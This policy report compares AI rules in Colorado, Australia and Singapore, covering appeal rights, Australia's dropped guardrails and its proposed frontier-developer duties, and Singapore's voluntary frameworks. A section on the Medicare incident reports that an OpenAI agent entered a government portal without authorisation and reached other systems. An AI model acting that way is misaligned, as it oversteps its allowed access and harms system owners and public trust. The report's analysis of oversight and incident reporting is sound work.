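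The bank must give notice before it uses the tool. A prominent public notice is enough, so the applicant may see only a link near the application form. If the bank rejects her, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. It must also tell her how to use her rights and how to get more information, including the tool's name, its developer and the sources of her data. Federal law already requires lenders to give specific reasons for a rejection, and the bank can put those reasons and the Colorado disclosures in one letter.

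She has two main rights after a rejection:

- **Correction.** She can ask the bank to correct factual errors in her data, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. She can't demand a correction of a score, prediction or opinion.
- **Human review.** She can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not simply default to the tool's output.

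### What the draft rules add

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft published on 11 August, would make these rights much stronger. A bank would have to give the principal reasons for its decision, disclose any score behind them and name each source of data. Citing its "internal standards" would not be enough. A bank that couldn't explain how the tool influenced the decision would be in breach, which could rule out some tools.

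If the bank got data from someone else and has no documents to support it, the applicant's word would be enough to show that the data is wrong. If she asked, the bank would then have to repeat the decision with the corrected data.

A human review would have to finish within 45 days. Where feasible, the reviewer couldn't be the person who made the original decision or their subordinate, and the review couldn't use an automated decision tool. A bank that refused a review would have to prove that the review wasn't commercially reasonable, given the bank's size, the cost and the harm to the applicant. Under the draft, a review would be presumed reasonable when the harm is severe and irreversible and concerns a basic need such as housing.

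Weiser's office held a public hearing on 26 October. Business groups asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The department has said only that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which, as Crenshaw points out, doesn't bind it later. He also thinks a large company can't feasibly name every data source when its suppliers buy from other suppliers.

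Consumer advocates also objected to the draft rules. EPIC, a privacy group, told the hearing that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argued in a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that inviting people to appeal is not enough to give them a right to review, because they must first be able to find out what may have gone wrong.

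The law requires Weiser to adopt final rules on explanations, correction and review by 1 January, the day companies must start following them. The Chamber has a fair point about timing, because a bank can prepare its notices from the statute alone but can't design a review process until it knows who may do the reviewing.

### Enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. A breach counts as a deceptive trade practice under state consumer law and can lead to civil penalties. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct any problem the office thinks can be corrected, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. People whose rights a company ignores can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under this law.

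Lawmakers gave his department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would take up two-fifths of one employee's time.

Existing discrimination law is probably the bigger threat to a company with a biased tool. The new law confirms that both the developer and the deployer can be liable under existing discrimination law, in proportion to their fault. It also voids contract terms that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto the other party, as long as the deployer used the tool as the developer intended. A developer therefore can't sell an untested tool to a bank and make the bank promise to pay for any lawsuit.

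### Assessment before use, or notice and appeal after

One argument for notice and appeal is cost. A risk management programme costs much the same whether a company makes ten decisions a year or ten thousand. A restaurant that uses software to choose one cook from ten applicants would spend far less on sending nine letters and answering the occasional complaint than on an impact assessment. The difference matters in a law with no exemption for small companies. Appeals also catch mistakes that testing misses, since comparing two groups will not reveal that one applicant's file contains a stranger's debt.

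No one knows how much cheaper the new approach will be. Crenshaw complains that the department has published no quantitative analysis of what its rules will cost businesses, and his objections suggest that detailed notices can be expensive too.

The case for prior assessment is that without it, nobody has to look for bias until it has harmed someone, and perhaps not even then. In the EU example, the original tool wrongly rejected 900 of the 9,000 good borrowers. Retraining it with rent records after it failed a test reduced that number to 684, so the test helped 216 people.

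Suppose the bank skips the test and relies on appeals. If one in ten of the 900 asks for a review and half of those succeed, 45 people get their loans. Almost half of the 900 would have to appeal for appeals to match the test. If people in both groups appeal and succeed at the same rate, the gap between the groups falls only from 10 percentage points to 9.5.

Even those assumptions may be too optimistic. The reason given in the letter to a rejected minority applicant, that her credit history is too short, is true, so she has nothing to correct. In one of the August draft's examples, a reviewer checks why a customer was refused a store credit card, finds that the tool worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and doesn't need to do anything more. A biased tool that works as its developer designed it could pass such a review every time. Under the draft, reviewers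 should consider new evidence when a tool lacked important information, so an applicant who sends proof that she has always paid her rent might do better, but she would have to guess that rent records could help.

Discrimination law partly fills the gap, because the risk of a lawsuit gives careful companies a reason to test their systems for bias. But someone has to suspect a pattern before suing, and that is hard when applicants see only their own results.

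The argument for testing first is stronger for lending and large-scale hiring. One test by the developer can serve every bank that buys the tool, so the cost per applicant is small, while appeals leave most of the harm uncorrected. Notice and appeal is a sensible rule for the restaurant. Colorado could have kept the testing duty for developers and large deployers and given everyone else the lighter duties. Weiser can't restore the old duties by regulation, but a rule making developers disclose their tests, or that they did none, would at least let banks avoid untested tools.

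## Australia: from proposed guardrails to duties for frontier developers

Like Colorado, Australia planned broad duties for high-risk AI and then dropped them, but at an even earlier stage. The federal government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" in September 2024 and set them aside in December 2025 without introducing a bill. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website, the government promised six new duties that would apply only to frontier developers. Parliament has not yet passed a law on these, so the only binding rules are general ones, such as consumer and privacy law.

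### The ten guardrails

The Australian government began consulting on AI rules in 2023. In January 2024 it reported a broad consensus that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough to prevent harm. That September, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which describes the country's regulatory system as "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Its examples of harm include CV-screening software that discriminated by sex or ethnicity and a face recognition system that falsely matched African American faces up to 100 times as often as white ones.

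The guardrails would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, covering governance, staff skills and a plan for complying with the law
2. run a risk management process
3. protect the system and manage the quality and origin of its data
4. test the model or system before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make meaningful human oversight possible
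6. tell people about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content
7. give affected people a way to challenge the outcome
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain so that they can deal with risks
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance
10. carry out conformity assessments to show that they comply

Most of the list resembles the EU's duties for high-risk systems. The department wanted to place each duty on whoever could best prevent harm before anyone came into contact with the system.

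For example, the first guardrail would have required a company selling software that ranks job applicants to decide who is accountable for the software, make sure those people had the necessary skills, and publish the arrangement. A regulator investigating a complaint would then have known whom to ask.

Testing would have started during development. The company might have measured how often the software ranked a woman below an equally qualified man, corrected the problem, and kept measuring once employers were using the product. The department asked for "appropriate performance metrics" but set no passing score, so the company would have chosen its own, as developers do under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act.

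The conformity assessment would have involved checking the software against the guardrails before it went on sale and, as Clayton Utz's *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* explains, periodically after that. The department left open whether the developer, an outside assessor or a public body would do the checking. The repeat checks would have gone further than EU law, which requires a new assessment of hiring software only after a substantial modification. They would have been useful because such software can become less accurate when the mix of applicants changes, even if the code stays the same.

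### Two ways to count as high-risk

The department proposed to judge a system's risk by its use if the developer knew or could foresee that use. It offered principles instead of a fixed list like the EU's. The law firm Sparke Helmore summarises them as covering effects on human rights, physical and mental health, a person's legal position or reputation, the collective rights of a group, and society as a whole. Companies would also have had to consider how severe and widespread the effects could be. Software that ranks job applicants would probably have qualified as high-risk because it can discriminate. The government's examples of low-risk uses were planning parcel deliveries, monitoring the weather and managing traffic flow.

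Principles can cover a new use without an amendment, but companies have to guess how a regulator will apply them. The technology industry wanted more certainty. In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High Risk AI Settings* (2024), the Australian Information Industry Association asked for a "whitelist" of uses that serve the public good, such as cyber defence. A blanket exemption would have been too generous, because a defence tool that wrongly disconnects a hospital's computers can hurt people. Officials could instead have exempted only low-risk defence tools.

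General-purpose models were the other high-risk category, because the department reasoned that nobody can foresee all the risks of such a model. It asked whether the guardrails should apply to every general-purpose model or only to those selected by indicators of risk, according to MinterEllison's *Responsible use of AI*.

Covering every model would have included many small companies. The paper's definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts or combines AI models, so a two-person start-up that fine-tuned a small language model could have had the same ten duties as OpenAI. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary of one submission to the consultation, objects that a single set of guardrails for all models and companies would probably lead to too much regulation, too little, or both. The objection is convincing, because ten general duties are a heavy load for the start-up, and none of them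 specifically requires OpenAI to check whether a model can hack into a power station.

### Three options for a law, and a standard in the meantime

The department set out three ways to make the guardrails binding:

- **Domain-specific.** Parliament would add the guardrails to existing laws, such as those on medical devices or consumer protection.
- **Framework.** One new law would set out the definitions and guardrails, and Parliament would amend existing laws to apply them.
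- **Whole of economy.** A new AI Act would apply the guardrails across all industries.

The first option would have kept each subject with a regulator that already understood it, but similar tools could have had different rules, and a tool that fitted no existing law would have had no rules. The framework would have made the rules consistent, but they would still have applied to companies only through existing laws. An AI Act would have left the fewest gaps, but it would have given banks, hospitals and others another law to follow on top of their industry's own.

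Companies and the public could respond from 5 September to 4 October 2024. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October. That November, a Senate committee on AI recommended the third option.

The government had released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) alongside the proposals. Its first nine guardrails are almost the same as the proposed mandatory ones. The tenth asks organisations to consult the people their AI affects, rather than undergo a conformity assessment, so a company could follow the whole standard without having to prove it. The department recommended adopting the standard early to prepare for the planned law, which was never passed.

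### The case for relying on existing law

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, argued against the guardrails in an interim report in August 2025. It reasoned that AI mostly makes familiar harms easier or more common, and that laws which don't mention any particular technology already cover many of them. For example, a lender that discriminates breaks the law whether AI or an employee makes the decision. The commission wanted the government to pause the guardrails until it had finished reviewing its existing laws, repair any gaps it found, and write special rules for AI only where general ones could not work.

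It was also worried about slowing the adoption of AI, which it estimated could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. The guardrails would have put only part of that gain at risk, possibly a small part. The 2024 proposals paper had used similar figures to argue for regulation, because the department believed that low public trust was holding businesses back and that regulation would increase trust. Neither side measured the effect of the guardrails.

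The commission's argument works best for harms that victims can see. If a chatbot gives a customer false information about a refund, she finds out, and consumer law can help her. The argument is weaker for hidden bias, which the guardrails would have made developers look for before selling a product. The department had pointed out in 2024 that Australia had few rules aimed at the development of AI, unlike the development of gene and nuclear technology.

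### Six practices and a national plan

On 21 October 2025 the department published the Guidance for AI Adoption, a shorter successor to the voluntary standard. It recommends six practices:

1. decide who is accountable
2. understand impacts and plan accordingly
3. measure and manage risks
4. share essential information
5. test and monitor
6. maintain human control

These keep much of the guardrails' substance in a form that small businesses are more likely to read. They are still advice, and nobody checks whether companies follow them.

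The National AI Plan followed on 2 December 2025 and contained no mandatory guardrails. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), makes every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for identifying and responding to harm. The government promised to update existing laws and introduce "targeted" new ones where needed.

It also set up an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million. The institute's work includes technical assessments of AI systems, cooperation with other countries and published research, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025). The institute was to advise the government and existing regulators, but could not require developers to hand over models for testing.

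The strongest objection to the plan is that it relies on an approach the government had already found inadequate. In 2024 ministers accepted that voluntary measures were insufficient and that the regulatory system was not fit for purpose, but fifteen months later they chose voluntary guidance and repairs to that same system. The Australian Government replied in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence Government response* (2026) that it protects people through the "ongoing review and adaptation of laws". According to the national plan, this approach also allows a quick response to new risks.

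Targeted amendments can be quicker than a general AI Act, as the repeated delays to the EU's rules suggest. But their speed depends on ministers making them, and by July 2026 many were still under consultation.

### What binds companies now

Four kinds of general law cover most of the ground in the meantime.

Consumer law bans misleading claims, so a company can't advertise its hiring software as free of bias if it has no basis for saying so. It also gives buyers remedies for faulty products.

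Discrimination law covers unintended as well as deliberate bias. A rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group and is not reasonable in the circumstances. The original credit-scoring tool in the EU example could be unlawful on this basis but, as in Colorado, someone would first have to discover that it disadvantages a group.

Online safety law lets officials act against harmful material such as intimate images shared without consent. Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* describes the existing model as based on users' complaints. The government wants to add a digital duty of care, which would require companies to assess and reduce risks before harm occurs.

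Privacy law will cover automated decisions more directly from 10 December 2026, when new rules under a 2024 amending act take effect (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). The rules apply when an organisation uses a computer program and personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. They also apply when a person makes the final decision, if the program's work is substantially and directly related to it, so a bank can't avoid them simply by having a loan officer approve each result.

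The bank must explain in its privacy policy the kinds of personal information its programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or contribute to. It doesn't have to write to each rejected applicant, as a bank in Colorado will from January, or offer to have a person reconsider the decision. A customer who reads the policy will learn that software helps decide on loans, but not whether it affected her application or whether anyone has tested it for bias. Most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act.

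The further priorities ministers listed in July 2026 were, according to the Attorney-General's Department, the digital duty of care, a second round of privacy reform, AI safety at work, and possible changes to consumer law to deal with practices such as using surveillance to set retail prices. Fraser (2026) also lists a framework for the government's own automated decisions. In the department's summary, the government commits to legislating only for the duty of care. It commits to consulting on privacy and examining options for consumer law.

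### The return to legislation

A week earlier, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced a larger change in a speech at the University of Sydney, promising national standards for AI, backed by law. A new Office of AI in his department would draft them, and the government expected to introduce a bill in early 2027. According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, the standards would set rules on the energy use of data centres and make AI firms compensate Australian artists and writers.

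Safety was a smaller part of the announcement. In the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, presented the standards mainly as a way to attract investment "on Australia's terms". In a commentary, the ADM+S Centre, a university research centre on automated decision-making, called the standards a good starting point but said the government still had much more to do about other risks, including deepfakes, propaganda and unsafe health apps.

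The government had therefore already decided to legislate on AI when it learned of the Medicare incident in September. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the November measures as a response to that incident, which is true of the safety duties but not of the decision to legislate.

### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for data about Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been asked to research medical spending. In *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, White calls this the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website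 without human instruction.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information. Albanese described the effect on privacy as minor. The agent also reached three other systems, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

The news spread slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

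| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system | 88 |
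| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI had sent its warning to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents (White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

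A reporting deadline would have solved only part of this problem. If the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches in the EU's Code of Practice had applied from 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due 24 days before it sent the email. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI found the incident only when it looked back through billions of test and training runs. A company that checks its logs only twice a year could meet any such deadline and still report an incident six months after it happened. Australia therefore needs a duty to monitor agents while they run as well as a duty to report what they did.

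### The review and its 18 recommendations

Albanese ordered a rapid review in September. The government released the recommendations on 10 November and accepted all 18. The prime minister's department (PM&C) ran the review with security agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but calls the company's later engagement constructive.

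The review also criticised the government, whose procedures work well for ordinary cyberattacks but were not designed for an incident in which nobody intended an attack. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they did not consider the wider consequences early enough. The review calls for agencies to share information faster, have fewer outdated systems and fewer internet-connected ones, and use more AI in defence. These steps would also help against human hackers, and the government can take most of them without waiting for a bill.

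The third recommendation is that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with a time limit. Reports would cover break-ins and misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developer did not intend. The fourth is that it explore ways to encourage prompt reporting of incidents and near misses. One option is to protect companies that report, much as Australia's "limited use" rules restrict what officials can do with information a company shares about a cyberattack. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no reporting duty and sets no start date.

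The new regulator may lack the evidence to fine a company if it can never use the company's reports against it, but developers have a reason to investigate less if it always can. Lawmakers could protect reports of near misses, which regulators might otherwise never hear about, and leave companies liable when an agent breaks into someone's system.

The first two recommendations ask the government to work more closely with frontier developers, for example by exchanging staff, and to encourage them to set up research and safety work in Australia. The reviewers think this would give the government leverage. Australia needs people who understand these models from the inside, but an official who has spent a year at OpenAI may find it awkward to help penalise the company, and a government seeking a developer's investment could lose it by fining the developer. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop*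 (2026) describes how difficult it is for the government to balance cooperation with enforcement.

### The six proposed duties

On the same day, Albanese announced mandatory safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The government's six proposed duties are broad, and each still needs a good deal of detail in the future bill.

| A frontier developer would have to | What the bill still has to settle |
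|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | How strong the controls must be, and against whom |
| Identify and manage serious risks from its models | Which risks are "serious", and how much risk is acceptable |
| Rapidly notify the Australian government of incidents | What counts as an incident, how fast is "rapidly", and when the clock starts |
| Allow independent evaluation of its models | Who evaluates, who pays, what access they get, and whether they must finish before release |
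| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | What a framework must contain, and whether the developer chooses its own limits |
| Respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes | Who writes the updates, and how long developers have to comply |

The list has much in common with the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, but these duties would be binding. A duty to allow independent evaluation would also go further than the laws of California and New York, neither of which requires outside testing. However, the duty would achieve little if a developer could choose a friendly evaluator and wait until a month after release to show it the model.

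The first duty would cover development as well as deployment. Australia could avoid the EU's dispute about models that escape during testing by imposing the duty on the company, regardless of the model's status. It would still have trouble with a developer that does no business in Australia but whose agents can reach Australian websites just as easily.

It is still unclear which companies the law would cover. The government describes frontier AI companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). It has announced no threshold for training compute or revenue. Without one, a developer a few months behind the leaders would not know whether it had to comply.

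Australia has not yet legislated these duties, although some headlines, including the one above Mills's article, describe them as already law. The government has not set a date for introducing a bill, but one is expected in early 2027.

### Penalties and a possible crime

A new regulator would enforce the duties and could impose "significant" penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government has not specified an amount, and "significant" could mean anything from California's limit of $1 million per violation to the EU's 3% of worldwide turnover. It is also unclear whether the regulator could stop a release or withdraw a model, and how it would divide the work with the AI Safety Institute.

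The review's eighth recommendation is that officials consider criminal penalties, as well as civil ones, for extreme breaches of regulation. They would also consider an offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent". Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes this offence as a world first. Australia has applied the same general idea to bribery since 2024, making companies criminally liable for failing to prevent people who work for them from bribing foreign officials.

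Criminal law normally requires intent or recklessness, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agent to enter the portal. An offence of this kind would address that gap by letting prosecutors ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps, such as limiting the agent's access to the internet. But no one has settled what steps are reasonable for a technology whose behaviour even its developers can't fully predict, and it would be unfair to convict a company for missing a precaution that nobody had yet thought of. The six duties could define those steps, so it would make sense to pass them first.

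The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants AI company executives to be criminally liable because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. The proposed offence would apply to the company, which can't go to prison, so it would mostly lead to another fine. To meet Walsh's objection, lawmakers would need to create a separate offence for executives.

According to Bot Mutiny, no criminal penalties await OpenAI for the Medicare break-in. Journalists asked Albanese whether the company would have broken the planned law, but he avoided a direct answer. The answer depends on terms the government has yet to define. The email came 83 days after the break-in, which would hardly count as "rapidly" in the ordinary sense unless the delay is counted from when OpenAI noticed the break-in.

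### What happened to the high-risk uses

The 2024 proposal covered both risky uses and general-purpose models, but the six duties cover only the most advanced of those models. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) links the new measures to unease over a string of hacking incidents, which helps to explain the narrower scope. A break-in at a government website is easier to identify than harm from a hiring tool that marks down older applicants, which may never make the news.

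There is also a good argument for starting with frontier developers, because they are few, they can afford evaluators, and existing Australian law barely covers how they train and test models. The Productivity Commission's case for general laws is weakest for these developers and stronger for hiring or lending, where discrimination law already applies. But the commission's approach also depended on finding and fixing the gaps in those laws, and one gap is the lack of any duty to test for bias. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have no new duties under the planned standards. From 10 December, larger employers that use the software will have to mention it in their privacy policies.

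## Singapore: voluntary frameworks, testing tools and accredited testers

Singapore has no general AI law and has not announced plans for one. The government publishes voluntary frameworks, gives companies free software for testing their AI and, since October 2026, has run a scheme that accredits private testing firms. Most of these programmes come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media. Laws on subjects such as personal data and elections also apply to AI, and the central bank has written guidelines that banks have good reason to follow.

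### Why there is no general AI law

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which oversees IMDA, does not rule out regulation. In July 2026 the member of parliament Alex Yeo asked what would make a high-risk use of AI warrant it. MDDI (2026) replied that this depends on how people use the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm. The ministry believes existing laws already cover many AI risks. Where they don't, it promises to act once it can design a suitable response.

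These factors are sensible, but a company can't use them to predict whether its product will be regulated next. Other members of parliament have asked for something firmer. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn Singapore's framework for AI agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) answered that it would watch how each sector used agents and adjust the framework, but it didn't say what would trigger enforceable standards. In August, Cai Yinzhou asked whether high-consequence uses would face mandatory requirements, and MDDI (2026) referred him to the July answer.

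The July answer explains that the government likes to start with guidelines because, although they "may not be for compliance at the outset", they give regulators useful feedback for later policies.

It probably also matters that Singapore has no frontier developer of its own and wants to become a hub for AI companies. A developer would be reluctant to leave the EU market over a strict rule, but it would lose little by leaving out a country of about six million people.

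### The frameworks of 2019, 2020 and 2024

IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission published the first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. Both deal mainly with AI that makes or supports decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. They recommend that such decisions be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems put people's interests first. The advice covers a company's internal governance, the role of people in decisions, the handling of data and models, and communication with those affected.

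The part on people's role in decisions is the most practical. A company places each decision on a grid that rates the likelihood and severity of harm separately, so rare but severe harms aren't grouped with frequent but minor ones. It then picks one of three arrangements. A person can make the decision with advice from the AI, the AI can decide alone, or a person can supervise the AI and step in when something looks wrong. An online shop might let software choose which shoes to recommend, while a hospital would leave a diagnosis to a doctor.

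The grid doesn't work well for a chatbot, which can give medical advice in one conversation and write a poem in the next. In May 2024 IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, published a separate framework for generative AI. It covers nine subjects:

- accountability
- data
- trusted development and deployment
- incident reporting
- testing and assurance
- security
- content provenance, meaning ways to show where a piece of content came from
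- safety and alignment research
- AI for the public good

The 2024 framework addresses model developers and governments as well as the companies that use AI. It suggests dividing responsibility according to how much control each company has, as cloud providers and their customers already do. It also proposes that developers disclose basic facts about a model, such as its training data, test results and known risks, in a standard form like a food label. EU law now requires developers to give much of this information to the companies that build on their models, but in Singapore disclosure is still only a suggestion. IMDA's later transparency guidelines for chatbots, which cover capabilities, limitations and safeguards, are also a "voluntary baseline", according to MDDI.

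### The framework for AI agents

IMDA launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. It addresses AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary and covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

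A person may notice a chatbot's wrong answer, but an AI agent can act on a mistake, such as by paying the wrong supplier, before anyone checks. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists five kinds of harm: mistakes, unauthorised actions, unfair treatment, data leaks and disruption to connected systems. An agent that deletes the code a company's service runs on, an example from Rajah & Tann Asia, belongs in the last group.

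The framework has four dimensions, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* summarises.

The first is to assess and limit the risks before deployment. An organisation chooses tasks that suit an agent, considering how much error the work can tolerate and whether the agent would handle sensitive data. It then restricts the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.

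The second is to make people meaningfully accountable. Organisations define checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's proposed actions, especially those that are high-stakes or irreversible. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent when an organisation runs many. The checkpoints therefore have to be few enough for staff to take each one seriously.

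The third dimension is technical controls throughout the agent's life, including baseline tests and a list of approved services it may contact. Under the fourth, which concerns users, an organisation should tell people that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and which data it can see, and should train staff who work with it.

Suppose an online furniture shop gets 600 refund requests a month and wants an agent to handle them. The shop could give the agent the same login as its customer service staff, who can see every order and refund any amount. Under the framework it would instead set limits like these:

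- The agent can open only the order that the customer is asking about.
- It can refund up to S$100 (about US$75) per order, and only to the card that paid.
- All its refunds together can't exceed S$1,500 a day.
- A member of staff must approve anything larger.

If 90% of requests are for S$100 or less, staff review only 60 a month. If the agent starts refunding everyone on a Saturday morning and nobody notices until Monday, the shop loses at most S$3,000. The limits reduce the severity of a failure whatever its cause, so the shop doesn't need to know how likely the agent is to fail.

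If the S$100 limit applied to each refund instead of each order, the agent could pay back S$400 on one order in four parts. The shop should also build the limits into its payment system, because an agent with only written instructions may ignore them, or a customer may talk it into an exception.

### What companies must do by law

In its reply to an earlier question about agents, MDDI (2025) names several general laws that cover AI risks, including the Personal Data Protection Act. The Act requires organisations to have a valid basis for using personal data and to protect it with reasonable security. For larger companies, the maximum penalty is 10% of annual turnover in Singapore or S$1 million, whichever is higher.

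The Act applies whatever technology is used. An employee of the food company Bee Cheng Hiang sent emails using an AI-generated script, which exposed the addresses of more than 95,000 customers, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). The company had the same duty to protect those addresses as if the employee had written the script himself. But data protection law doesn't require anyone to test a system for bias, and it gives rejected applicants no general right to an explanation.

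Employment law has a larger gap than the government's replies suggest. In its 2025 reply, the government listed the Workplace Fairness Act among the laws that already cover AI risks, but in July 2026 the ministry called the Act "upcoming". Parliament passed it in January 2025 to stop employers from treating people worse because of characteristics such as age, sex or race. The Act applies to decisions made because of those characteristics, so even once it starts, it may not cover software that disadvantages older applicants without anyone intending it. Australian discrimination law covers such unintended effects.

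Singapore does write narrow laws when it sees a specific danger. In October 2024, before a general election, parliament banned a type of deepfake. The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act makes it an offence to publish online election advertising that meets all of these conditions:

- It contains digitally generated or manipulated content.
- The content shows a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
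- It is realistic enough for some members of the public to believe it.

The ban applies only from the formal calling of an election until the polls close. It covers fakes made with ordinary photo editing as well as AI, whether flattering or hostile. Officials can order people and platforms to take the content down, and a social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

This law is an example of what the ministry means by acting where existing measures fall short. The harm was easy to define, there was a deadline, and lawmakers could describe the banned conduct in a few sentences. A biased hiring tool is much harder to define this way.

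Some products also need approval before sale. AI that diagnoses or helps treat patients can count as a medical device, and developers must register all but the lowest-risk devices with the Health Sciences Authority. The health ministry's AI guidelines for hospitals are advisory.

### The central bank's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The first main sections take effect on 7 October 2027 and the rest on 7 October 2028, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

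MAS issues legally binding rules as notices, not guidelines. It says that breaching a guideline is not a criminal offence and brings no civil penalty, but that how well an institution follows the guidelines may affect how MAS rates the institution's risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* makes the guidelines sound like law by describing "requirements" that "enter into force" on those dates.

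That rating gives the guidelines more force than IMDA's frameworks have. MAS licenses banks, inspects them and can tell them to hold more capital, so a bank would not want to have to explain to MAS why it keeps no list of its AI systems. A furniture shop that ignores IMDA's agent framework has no such supervisor to answer to.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations from MAS. Institutions should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks across a system's life, manage the risks of AI from other companies, and do all this in proportion to the risk. Under the November 2025 draft of the guidelines, a bank would find out where its staff use AI, keep an up-to-date inventory and assess how much each use matters, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence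 Risk Management*. The draft based that assessment on the AI's possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it.

A bank might use one AI system to draft minutes of meetings and another to freeze accounts suspected of money laundering. A mistake in the minutes is slightly embarrassing and a colleague can correct it, but a wrongly frozen account can leave a customer unable to pay the rent. If no one reviews the freezes, the bank also relies on that system completely. The bank could check the minutes lightly, but it would test the second system before use, look for groups of customers whose accounts are frozen too often, and put someone in charge of reversing mistakes. Rahmat Lim lists fairness, human oversight, testing and monitoring among the draft's controls over an AI system's life cycle.

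The bank is still responsible if another company built the account-freezing system. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that this responsibility covers AI that outside companies develop, operate or provide. The EU puts most duties on the developer. Singapore's approach is simpler for MAS, which supervises banks but not software companies, and it gives banks a reason to demand test results from suppliers. But a small insurer may have little power to get them from a large technology company.

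The draft would have given institutions 12 months to prepare, but the final version gives them 24 months for the life-cycle controls. MAS therefore won't fully expect banks to test and monitor their systems in this way until October 2028, ten months after the EU's postponed duties for credit scoring are due to start. In the meantime, banks can use a toolkit for managing AI risks that MAS and 24 financial firms and other partners published in March, as Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) reports.

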